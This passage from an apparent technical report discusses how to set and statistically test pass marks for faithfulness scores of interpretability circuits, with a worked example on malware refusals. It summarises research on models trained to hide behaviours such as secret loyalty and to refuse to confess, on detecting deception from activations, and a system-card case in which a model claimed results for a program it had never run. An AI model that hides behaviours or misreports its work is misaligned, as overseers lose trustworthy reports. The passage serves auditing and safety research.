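A false pass is a wrong explanation that researchers accept, and a false fail is a right one that they reject.

Suppose half of all proposed explanations are wrong. Wrong ones pass a 70% mark with probability 0.20 and a 90% mark with probability 0.05. Right ones fail those marks with probability 0.02 and 0.30. With the 70% mark, the chance of a false pass is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and the chance of a false fail is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. With the 90% mark, the chances are 0.025 and 0.15. Setting the cost of a false fail at 1 gives these totals:

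| Cost of a false pass | 70% mark | 90% mark | Accept nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.175 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A pass mark of 70% is better than 90% if a false pass and a false fail cause equal loss. But 90% becomes the better mark when a false pass causes only about 1.9 times as much loss as a false fail, and it is much better at 20 times.

The last column shows the loss from accepting no explanations. This avoids every false pass but wrongly fails the half of explanations that are right. When a false pass does more than 14 times as much harm as a false fail, accepting none leads to less loss than using either mark, because even at the 90% mark, one in 15 of the explanations that pass is wrong. The right response is then to find a better test or base the decision on other evidence.

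The share of wrong explanations matters as much as the loss from each kind of error. If nine in ten explanations are wrong, which is plausible when an automated search proposes many candidates, the 90% mark does better by 0.075 to 0.182 even when both kinds of error cause equal loss.

Researchers have to estimate all of these inputs. They can get pass probabilities from models with planted circuits, though these may not carry over to ordinary models. The sizes of the losses are a matter of judgement, but only their ratio affects the choice. A company that can't say whether releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 or 100,000 times worse than a delay can still say that it is more than 14 times worse. The rule treats every explanation as either right or wrong, but many are partly right, so a fuller version would make the loss depend on how much the explanation misses.

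### What an average can hide

Suppose an explanation scores 95% on ordinary prompts and 0% on the 1% of prompts that trigger a harmful behaviour. Its average score is 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%, so it passes a 90% mark even though it explains nothing about the harmful behaviour.

Raising the mark on the average is a poor remedy. An explanation could score 100% on ordinary prompts and 0% on the triggers and still average 99%. With scores capped at 100%, guaranteeing at least 90% on the triggers takes an average of 99.9%:

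$$1 - 0.01 \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.999$$

For a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000, the average would have to be 99.999%.

The Mary and John circuit is a real example of this. It scored 95.6% but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. The rarity of errors only partly explains such gaps. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma-2 on hard multiple-choice science questions, where the model was wrong on 38% of the examples they used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

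A circuit can also score low on one group of prompts because that group contains more close calls, where a slight difference between circuit and model can flip the answer. Models' mistakes are often close calls. For Llama-3.1 on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of errors. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at right answers that were as close as the errors, the circuit matched 46.7% of them. Researchers who compare groups should therefore check whether one has more close calls.

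### Separate marks for high-risk inputs

The most direct solution is to score high-risk prompts separately and give them their own pass mark. The same rule for setting the mark applies, but a false pass counts as more harmful. A team might require 70% on ordinary prompts and 95% on prompts that ask for dangerous information.

Researchers have to collect the high-risk prompts on purpose. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 1% of the total. They also need to keep a pass mark for the ordinary prompts, because improving results on one group can worsen them on the other. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model's errors half the total weight in an automated search for the Mary and John circuit, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

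Separate pass marks only work for risks that somebody has thought of, because evaluators can't group the triggers of a harmful behaviour without knowing what they are.

### Worst-case scores

A worst-case score doesn't require researchers to name the risky inputs in advance. Three published circuits received this treatment from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs. Lower is better:

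| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the Mary and John circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism, and an average over all objects would mostly hide that gap. The prompts used only eight objects, so there may be other failures of this kind.

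But a bad worst case does not always mean a bad circuit, so someone has to read the failures before deciding what they mean. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same altered prompt, which contained an argument called "file" and pushed the circuit towards that answer. For Greater-Than, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten worst cases. The divergence was probably high because a late start year such as 94 leaves few valid answers, while the replacement year, 01, allows nearly all of them.

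The single worst score also tends to get worse as researchers test more prompts, so a high percentile makes a fairer pass mark. Researchers need only 59 random prompts to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile of error with about 95% confidence. The bound is the largest error in the sample, because the chance that all 59 errors fall below the true 95th percentile is only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The same method takes about 3,000 prompts for the 99.9th percentile. A sample of that size still has a 74% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000.

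Requiring a circuit to pass on every prompt would be too strict. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a poor circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence. Adding edges may then worsen the match on that prompt, even as the circuit gets closer to the model's full mechanism. For single prompts, the paper favours a pessimistic score that can't get worse as the circuit grows.

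Some researchers prove a worst case instead of sampling it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit qualifies if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input in a region around a set of examples:

$$\lVert f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{model}}(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

This guarantee is much stronger than an average because it covers every input in the region. But someone still has to choose δ, which is itself an acceptable loss. The proof also covers only inputs close to the examples, so it would not cover a trigger that looks nothing like them.

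### Inspecting the remainder

Researchers can also test what the explanation leaves out. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt, then scores all the edges outside it as another circuit. On nine categories of exam questions, these leftover circuits did about as badly as random ones.

A low score doesn't show that the remainder is unimportant. The remainders scored badly even when the proposed circuit was also poor, because neither part could produce the answer alone. In the rare-trigger example, the remainder could contain the entire harmful mechanism and still score near zero on ordinary prompts.

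The prompts that the explanation fails to cover are more informative. Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the share of prompts on which removing the proposed components changes the model's behaviour by at least a chosen amount. If coverage is 99%, a researcher can read the other 1% and look for a pattern. Barez and colleagues also recommend narrowing the claim to match the search. Evidence can support the claim that no deception circuit was found among the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, but not the claim that no deception circuit exists.

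### Evidence that links faithfulness to outcomes

To derive an acceptable loss, researchers would need to know how success at the intended task changes with the recovery score. If engineers fixed 80% of faults with circuits that score 90%, and 75% with circuits that score 70%, the extra 20 points would hardly matter. No published study appears to map recovery scores to outcomes like this.

The nearest evidence is the misranking test by Geng and colleagues. In 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs from pretrained models, depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. A useless score would get about half of the pairs wrong, so faithfulness carries some information. But a score that reliably ranks the right circuit first can still misrank the wrong ones. In one model with a planted circuit, no altered circuit scored higher than the true one,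 yet the score misranked 4.5% of the pairs of altered circuits. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model 11.6 percentage points less often, on average, than the lower-scoring one.

These comparisons test which of two circuits is better, so they can't show what a circuit that scores 70% is good for. They also measure the circuit's own behaviour under ablation, which may differ from how much the circuit helps a person or an auditing system.

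A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's own written explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. The explanations improved the predictions. The same test would work with a circuit as the explanation. Barez and colleagues propose a version with human observers, and a similar test for debugging that compares how many errors people fix with and without the explanation.

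There is also evidence that an explanation can score highly and still leave out the useful part of a model. *Faithful to What?* (2025) approximated neural networks that predict numerical values with simple linear formulas. Some formulas matched the network's output closely but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. The small mismatch contained much of what made the network useful. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that, for sparse autoencoders, the error in the rewritten activations has no clear relationship to the error in the model's predictions. Measuring the effect on the output instead is good for comparing autoencoders, but the paper holds that the usual output measures can't show whether a single autoencoder is good enough, which is the judgement a pass mark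 requires.

### Finding planted faults and detecting deception

The largest of these tests of practical use does not use faithfulness scores. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

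With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to complete, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped less. They helped most on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

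Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or couldn't separate from noise, so the value of an explanation depends partly on who uses it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than current models. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

Success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test but fail on the real target. One obvious alternative here is that a tool might detect traces of the training that planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques revealed the training content of some document-trained models. Those were also the models on which the tools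 helped most.

For deception, Barez and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who detected hidden deceptive behaviour from the activations of models trained to have it. Such a detector can work even if no one knows how the model produces the deception. Its success is a reason to trust detectors for known problems, but it doesn't show how faithful a circuit has to be.

Researchers cannot yet use outcomes to set an acceptable loss for any of the four uses. This is manageable for debugging and monitoring, because developers can measure the outcome itself. For a claim that a dangerous behaviour is absent, they cannot measure the outcome and have no score that predicts it. Researchers could at least narrow this gap by planting faults in models, giving investigators circuits with scores from 50% to 99%, and recording how many faults the investigators find at each level.

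### What a developer's safety document relies on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows how a developer uses such evidence before a release. The assessment is mostly behavioural, with an analysis of the model's internals as a check. An AI investigator looked through transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote, using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions.

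The investigator found patterns such as the model knowingly making something up or acting as if a hidden grader were watching. The standard was a five-point rating of how informative the decoded state was about the model's motives, followed by human review. The section on this analysis sets no minimum faithfulness score for the descriptions. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

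This standard is reasonable for finding leads, because people can check many of them. In one session, the model wrote that a new version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in its runs. The descriptions indicated that the model had never run the program, and the transcript confirms this, since the session had no way to execute code. Other descriptions are harder to check. Several implied that the model regarded a long emotional support conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The only outside support came much later, when the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the conversation was a test.

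The analysis is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden motives. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts, so the investigator had little chance of finding bad motives behind normal-looking behaviour. The activations came from an early version of the model. Even a high reconstruction score would not show that the descriptions were true.

### Near-total recovery or a partial explanation

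Some people, such as the researcher who proposed 99%, would set a very high mark for every use. The best argument for this is that a small unexplained share can matter a great deal, as the missing 1.8% did for the GPT-4 autoencoder. An unexplained share of that size could easily include a dangerous behaviour.

The reply is that many tasks require understanding only a small part of the model. An engineer can fix a bug without understanding the rest, and a monitor can detect a known kind of deception without explaining it. Barez and colleagues add that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful systems, and that partial understanding with good behavioural safeguards may be enough for general services. They make an exception for high-stakes uses.

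The reply is convincing wherever people can check the result directly, so a 99% mark would be needlessly strict for debugging. It fails for claims that a harmful behavior is absent, but a 99% average fails there too, because a circuit can reach that average while scoring zero on every prompt that triggers the harm. Those claims need high marks on the dangerous inputs and a search of the remainder. Current circuits, even the weight-sparse ones, are far from meeting that standard. Gao and colleagues, who built the weight-sparse circuits, say that safety guarantees from interpretability require a way to validate faithfulness.

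## Fourth step: test the score against the pass mark

A circuit that scores 74% on 200 prompts could still score below a 70% pass mark across all the prompts the claim covers. The lower end of the confidence interval, not just the score, therefore has to be above the pass mark.

### How many prompts a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for the average of any score between 0 and 1. Researchers have to draw the prompts independently and at random, and fix their number in advance. With $n$ prompts and a permitted error rate of $\delta$, the interval extends this far to each side of the observed score:

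$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $\delta$ is 0.05. With 200 prompts, the half-width is 9.6 points, so a score of 74% has an interval from 64.4% to 83.6% and does not establish 70%. To find how many prompts would be enough, we can rearrange the formula for a half-width of $\varepsilon$, here 4 points:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{3.689}{2 \times 0.04^2} \approx 1{,}153$$

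A team should plan for more prompts than this. If the circuit's true score is 74%, about half of all samples will give a lower figure, and the circuit will then fail. When each prompt is scored as right or wrong, the circuit needs about 2,300 prompts to have a 90% chance of passing. Scores closer to the pass mark need many more, and a gap of 1 point instead of 4 needs 16 times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality gives cautious intervals because it allows for the most variable scores possible. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, note that these intervals don't get narrower when the scores vary little. The usual normal approximation would need only about 460 right-or-wrong prompts for a half-width of 4 points, and Asiaee considers it useful when the sample is large and fixed in advance. With 200 prompts, though, its half-width is still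 6 points, so the 74% circuit fails under both methods.

The formula also works only for an average of separate scores, and the ratio of totals is not one. Researchers can instead take the amount the circuit restored on each prompt, subtract 70% of that prompt's gap, and average the differences. The average is above zero exactly when the ratio of totals is above 70%. In the earlier two-prompt example, the circuit restored 3.2 of a gap of 4.0, a difference of 0.4, and 0.1 of a gap of 0.5, a difference of -0.25, so the average is 0.075. These differences have no fixed range, so researchers need to use the normal approximation or cap extreme values.

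It is easy to overlook whether test prompts are independent. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) study surveys in which each person makes several choices. They treat the person as the independent unit, because counting every choice separately would understate the uncertainty. Prompts built from a few sentence templates can have the same problem, depending on what the claim covers. For example, 1,153 random prompts from 15 named templates are a fair sample for a claim about those templates, but for a claim about English sentences in general, the team has sampled only 15 sentence structures.

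### Checking the results as they arrive

A team might check the score after every 100 prompts and stop as soon as the lower bound is above the pass mark. Each check gives a bad circuit another chance to pass by luck, so the error rate rises above 5%.

Molitor and colleagues simulated surveys in which nothing influenced people's choices. They tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, with an ordinary 5% test. In about 35% of the simulations, the test found a nonexistent effect at some point. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that this figure rises to 100% with no limit on the sample size. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that ordinary intervals can fail for the same reason when evaluators of a language model use the results to decide when to stop asking questions.

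A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with (say) a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*). Researchers can therefore check the score as often as they like and stop at any point.

The simplest version gives each look at the data a small share of the permitted error. Asiaee allows $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ after the $n$th prompt, and these shares add up to $\delta$. This widens the interval's half-width at 1,153 prompts from 4.0 points to 8.9, and getting it down to 4.0 takes about 6,800 prompts. Howard and colleagues have better constructions that keep the interval within about twice the usual width.

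Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get narrower intervals by imagining a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be 70%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against it. After each prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(\text{score} - 0.70)$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the score. If the true average is 70%, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the money reaches $20, researchers can rule out 70%. They run the same game for every other possible average, and the interval contains the values they haven't ruled out.

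If a circuit scores 97% on every prompt and the stake is 0.5, the gambler's money grows by 13.5% with each prompt and passes $20 after 24 prompts. The simple confidence sequence would need 91 prompts to rule out 70%.

### Reporting the best of many circuits

Testing many circuits makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If 20 circuits have true scores just below the mark and each independently has a 2.5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time.

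The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of circuits. For 20 circuits, $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a half-width of 4 points takes 2,089 prompts instead of 1,153. For 1,000 circuits it takes 3,312, which is still less than three times the number for a single circuit. The count has to include every circuit the team tried, including those it didn't report.

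A team can also choose its best circuit on one set of prompts and test only that circuit on a fresh set. This needs no correction and is probably the better option when new prompts are easy to generate. But if the circuit fails and the team tests its second choice on the same fresh prompts, it needs a correction again.

Someone screening hundreds of components for leads can be less strict and limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those accepted. If a single circuit has to pass every test, such as meeting separate marks for ordinary and high-risk prompts, no correction is necessary because each extra requirement makes it harder to pass by luck. The same is true of the two one-sided tests for generic drugs.

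None of these methods accounts for how much the search result depends on chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new samples from the same data and repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was only 0.56.

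Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. For the Greater-Than task in a version of Llama 3.2, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that had only 3 edges in common. Yet the circuits disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. A confidence interval for either circuit would be correct, but it wouldn't show that a very different circuit does just as well. The team tentatively suggests a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

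### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* combines these methods into a procedure for interpretability. It starts by defining the quantity that researchers want to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from a stated population $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an internal change drawn from a stated intervention distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For a simplified network, $Y$ can be 1 if the network and the original give the same answer after both receive matching changes, and 0 otherwise. For a circuit, $Y$ is the recovery score on one prompt, clipped to $[0, 1]$, so $\theta$ is an average of ratios rather than a ratio of totals.

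The researcher then sets a pass mark and runs one test at a time, updating the confidence sequence after each. The claim is certified as soon as the lower bound reaches the mark. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified", which doesn't mean the claim is false.

The first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256 or fewer. One method removed units at random, another removed those whose activations varied least, and a third merged units and adjusted the rest of the network to compensate. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' values between two images, in both the original network and the reduced one. Each unit's value had a 10% chance of being swapped under mild interventions and a 50% chance under strong ones.

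| Reduced layer | Agreement, mild | Tests to certify 90%, mild | Agreement, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 units, least variable removed | 99.0% | 64 | 68.9% |
| 256 units, merged | 98.4% | 93 | 55.9% |
| 256 units, random removal | 95.4% | 249 | 52.1% |
| 128 units, least variable removed | 91.7% | 4,725 | 49.3% |
| 64 units, merged | 92.9% | 1,813 | 46.2% |

No reduced network came near 90% under strong interventions. A fourth method, structured pruning, agreed with the original network only about 10% of the time, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. Agreement was this low even when the method kept 384 of the 512 units, while removing the same number of units at random scored 98.8%. This gap may mean the method was applied incorrectly.

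The second experiment tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task:

| Heads restored | Recovery | Tests to certify 90% | Tests to certify 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

These figures use the betting method. With the simple confidence sequence, it took 1,875 tests to certify 90% for the 13-head circuit, and 2,000 tests were not enough for the 3-head circuit.

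The statistical guarantee held in Asiaee's stress test. In 500 runs on the digit network, Asiaee checked the 95% betting interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true score in 96.6% of runs.

The procedure also lets researchers run more tests on interventions where the explanation is likely to fail. A plain average would then make the explanation look worse than it is, so researchers weight each result to correct for how often they chose that kind of intervention. The weighting kept the estimates accurate, but in a comparison with five runs per method, ordinary random sampling had the lowest median number of tests, both for certifying a good network and for showing that a bad one fell short.

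### What certification leaves open

Certification controls sampling error, but it doesn't make the pass mark meaningful. For example, the randomly reduced network is certified at 90% after 249 mild tests, yet it agrees with the original only 52.1% of the time under strong ones. Both results are statistically sound, but whether the network passes depends on the strength of the interventions. Someone has to justify that choice separately.

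The mild test also has a high floor, because removing half of the units at random scores 95.4%. A 90% mark therefore can't support a claim that somebody chose the right units to keep. A mark halfway between that floor and 100% would be 97.7%, though this figure is rough because the floor comes from a single random reduction.

In GPT-2 small, the 3-head circuit contains only Name Mover Heads and leaves out the steps that determine which name to copy, yet it is certified at 90% almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit. The number of tests is a weak indicator of quality here because Asiaee caps the gambler's stake at 0.5, so even a circuit that scored 100% on every prompt would need 62 tests to be certified at 90%.

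Asiaee acknowledges these limits and says the procedure can reliably estimate a chosen quantity but cannot show whether that quantity captures the right mechanism.

### Rare failures

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for showing that failures are very rare. Even without a single failure, it would take about 1.5 million tests to bound the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The method used earlier to bound a high percentile of error needs far fewer. For a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when the number of independent tests is:

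$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.001)} \approx 2{,}995$$

If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. About 3,000 tests without a failure are therefore enough for a rate of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

A team that finds one failure can't keep adding tests until the score passes. If it had planned from the start to allow one failure, it would have needed about 4,740 tests. If it instead plans for 2,995 tests with no failures, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,740, the chance of wrongly accepting a 0.1% failure rate rises from 5% to 7.6%.

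The rule assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the model will receive in use, and that the team recognises every failure. Three thousand variations on 30 prompts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would only bound the failure rate below about 10%. The bound also stops applying if users change what they ask, or if someone deliberately searches for inputs that cause a failure. Even a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 1,000 failures a day in a system with a million daily conversations.

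### Predict–Intervene–Validate

A team can also avoid some of these errors by committing to its predictions before it has the data. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it along with its pass mark, and only then generate the test data. The test uses models that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
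2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism inside the network, with controls, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds in conditions unlike the original ones, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and tested the registered prediction on 300 new models. Of the models it flagged, 97.8% were flagged correctly, and it flagged 92.0% of the models it should have. Altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. If the trials were independent, the zero-failure rule would put the rate of exceptions below 0.8% for the 393 trials and below 1.9% for the 160 tests.

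The registered pass marks rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which shows that they could exclude something. The number of attempts also matters, because if all 15 hypotheses were worthless and each had a 5% chance of passing, two or more would pass by luck about 17% of the time. The later stages are therefore important evidence that the surviving mechanism is real.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive as language models train, keeps a public record of this kind. The project wrote its pass marks in a dated file before the data existed and recorded later changes as amendments. The record lists both failed and successful predictions. When a measurement failed its validity check, the prediction counted as neither a pass nor a failure. The project also trained three models for a later replication and left their results unread.

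Registration still relies on honesty. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one researcher said that it guarantees little unless authors follow their plans, and another's comments suggested they would have gone back to the test data. Outsiders can use a dated file to check when a team wrote down its pass mark, but not whether the team had already run the experiment privately.

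## Writing and maintaining a pass mark for safety claims

A company that uses an explanation to justify a safety decision should write down its pass mark before the test, in enough detail for an outsider to check it. The document needs eight entries:

1. The claim and its use: the model version, the components, the behaviour, and the decision that depends on them.
2. The exact score, with every choice that could change it.
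3. The floor, with the wrong explanations that the team tested to find it.
4. The acceptable loss, with the harm it would allow.
5. The pass mark.
6. The sample plan: the source and number of prompts, the error rate, and how many attempts the team gets.
7. The result that would refute the claim.
8. What happens after a pass, a near miss or a fail, and when the document expires.

The seventh entry is easy to write badly. Mechanistic Validity gives the example "The circuit is real unless ablation fails", which excludes almost nothing because a team can always add the missing component back and try again. Its index of requirements, *Criteria — Layer C*, has 27 one-line pass conditions and makes a good checklist for the evidence. But none of them covers what the explanation is for, so the fourth entry needs another source.

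The second entry has to be long. Mahale found that the conclusion changed between defensible settings 73% of the time, and that fixing the metric, the most influential single choice, lowered this by only 14 percentage points. A standard that fixes only the metric would therefore leave teams most of their freedom to choose a favourable result. Mahale also shows how to make the record checkable. Every number in the paper traces to a settings file, a random seed and a record of the software, and a script compares the numbers in the text with the stored results.

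### A filled-in example

Suppose a developer makes small updates to its model every week. The full test of whether the model still refuses to write malware takes two weeks, so the developer wants to run it only once a quarter. Between tests, it plans to freeze the circuit it believes controls these refusals and update only the rest of the model. This is safe only if the circuit does control them.

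| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | A 400-edge circuit in version 3 decides whether the model refuses a request for malware. If so, the developer can skip the full test between quarters. |
| Exact score | The share of prompts on which the circuit alone makes the same decision as the model, calculated separately for malware requests that the model refuses and harmless coding requests that it answers. The lower share counts. Everything outside the circuit gets activations from a random prompt of the other kind. |
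| Floor | 81%, from a circuit for refusing to help with fraud. The same search on shuffled labels reached 64%, and the best of 20 random circuits reached 9%. |
| Acceptable loss | 5 points, which allows at most 10 extra harmful answers a week. On harmless requests, it allows one wrong refusal in 20, which users would quickly report and the developer could reverse. |
| Pass mark | 95% |
| Sample plan | 311 prompts of each kind, from different users, drawn at random from recent traffic by an outside reviewer. The circuit passes with at most 8 disagreements on each kind. The team gets two attempts, the second on new prompts. |
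| Refutation | 24 or more disagreements on either kind, or a quarterly test that finds weaker refusals although the circuit has not changed. |
| Consequences | Pass: skip the full test until the next quarter. Near miss (no refutation, but 9 to 23 disagreements on at least one kind): keep running the full test, and revise the circuit once. Refutation: withdraw the claim. The document expires after six months or when the developer changes the circuit. |

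The score uses the lower of the two shares so that a circuit that refused everything would score zero. Such a circuit would match the model on all the malware requests but none of the harmless ones.

The acceptable loss comes from the harm. The model refuses 10,000 malware requests a week, and a separate filter blocks 98% of any harmful answers. In the worst case, an update breaks the refusal on every prompt where the circuit and the model disagree. With a 5% loss, that is 500 broken refusals a week, of which the filter misses 10:

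$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 10$$

Someone still has to decide that 10 a week is tolerable. Here the developer asked outside security specialists, who judged that 10 a week would add little to the malware already available but that 100 would matter. Others can challenge that judgement more easily than an unexplained 95%. The judgement also has to cover the total over the whole quarter, which could reach 130.

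The sample plan follows from the pass mark. If the true score is exactly 95%, the chance of 8 or fewer disagreements in 311 prompts is at most 2.5% in one attempt, or about 5% over two. A circuit that truly matches the model on 99% of both kinds of prompt will almost certainly pass at the first attempt. One that matches on 98% has only a 68% chance of doing so, so a team that expects 98% should plan for more prompts.

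The weakest part of the argument is its assumed worst case, because the actual outcome could be worse. An update could break refusals even on prompts where the circuit and the model agreed, for instance by making the other components suppress refusal more strongly than they did in the test. Attackers may also send requests unlike recent traffic. The quarterly test is meant to catch both problems, so it appears under refutation.

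A near miss doesn't count as a pass here because the fallback, continuing to run the full test, costs only time.

### One number, a derived number or tiers

The main reason to set a single fixed pass mark is to prevent bargaining. A developer usually has a good idea of what its circuit scores before anyone agrees on a mark. If the circuit scores 88% and the mark is open to argument, the developer will tend to find the reasons for 85% more convincing than the reasons for 90%, perhaps sincerely. A reviewer with less information and less time will find it hard to object. A fixed mark prevents this bargaining even if nobody can justify the exact number, just as a speed limit of 50 is useful although 48 would have worked as well.

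McCann found that pass marks fixed before the analysis made failures "sharp instead of negotiable", because no one could quietly weaken a claim after it failed. McCann credits three of the project's most useful results to fixing them in advance. A pass mark that everyone uses also lets people compare results over many years, which gave the 80–125% limits for generic drugs some of their credibility.

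But one number can't allow for differences in the floor or in how much loss each use can bear.

Deriving a mark for each claim solves both problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* partly supports this approach in its discussion of steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). It would require tests that represent the real task, rather than define steering "well" by an arbitrary threshold. That is sensible, but a representative test still needs a mark. Deriving one also takes work, and the record of non-inferiority trials suggests that many researchers will skip it if they can.

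Tiers are a compromise, with stricter rules for claims that could do more harm:

| If the claim is wrong | Example | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team loses hours or days | Debugging | Above the floor | The team |
| Users suffer, but the developer can see and reverse it | Monitoring | Derived from measured error rates | Someone outside the team |
| Serious harm could go unnoticed | Grounds for a release | Derived from the harm, with separate marks for high-risk prompts | An outside reviewer who can refuse |

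Tiers allow some bargaining again, because a team can describe a release claim as debugging. The reviewer should therefore assign the tier based on the decision that depends on the claim. Jumps between numerical marks can also produce odd results, as they did in the FDA's table for antibiotics. The tiers above differ in their rules but have no such jumps.

Tiers plus one uniform minimum would probably work best. For example, every safety claim might have to keep at least half of the range above its floor, and a derived mark would apply whenever it is stricter. In the malware example the minimum would be 90.5%, so the derived 95% applies. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the safety argument doesn't have to depend on it. The minimum is there to prevent a clever derivation from setting a mark near the floor.

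### Who sets the mark and who checks it

A drug company proposes its own margin, but the regulator has independent reviewers, can require the company to disclose unfavourable studies, and can refuse approval. AI developers in late 2026 face some checks of this kind, but nobody appears to apply them to faithfulness scores.

Outside assessors now work inside two of the leading developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. However, the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access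 to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

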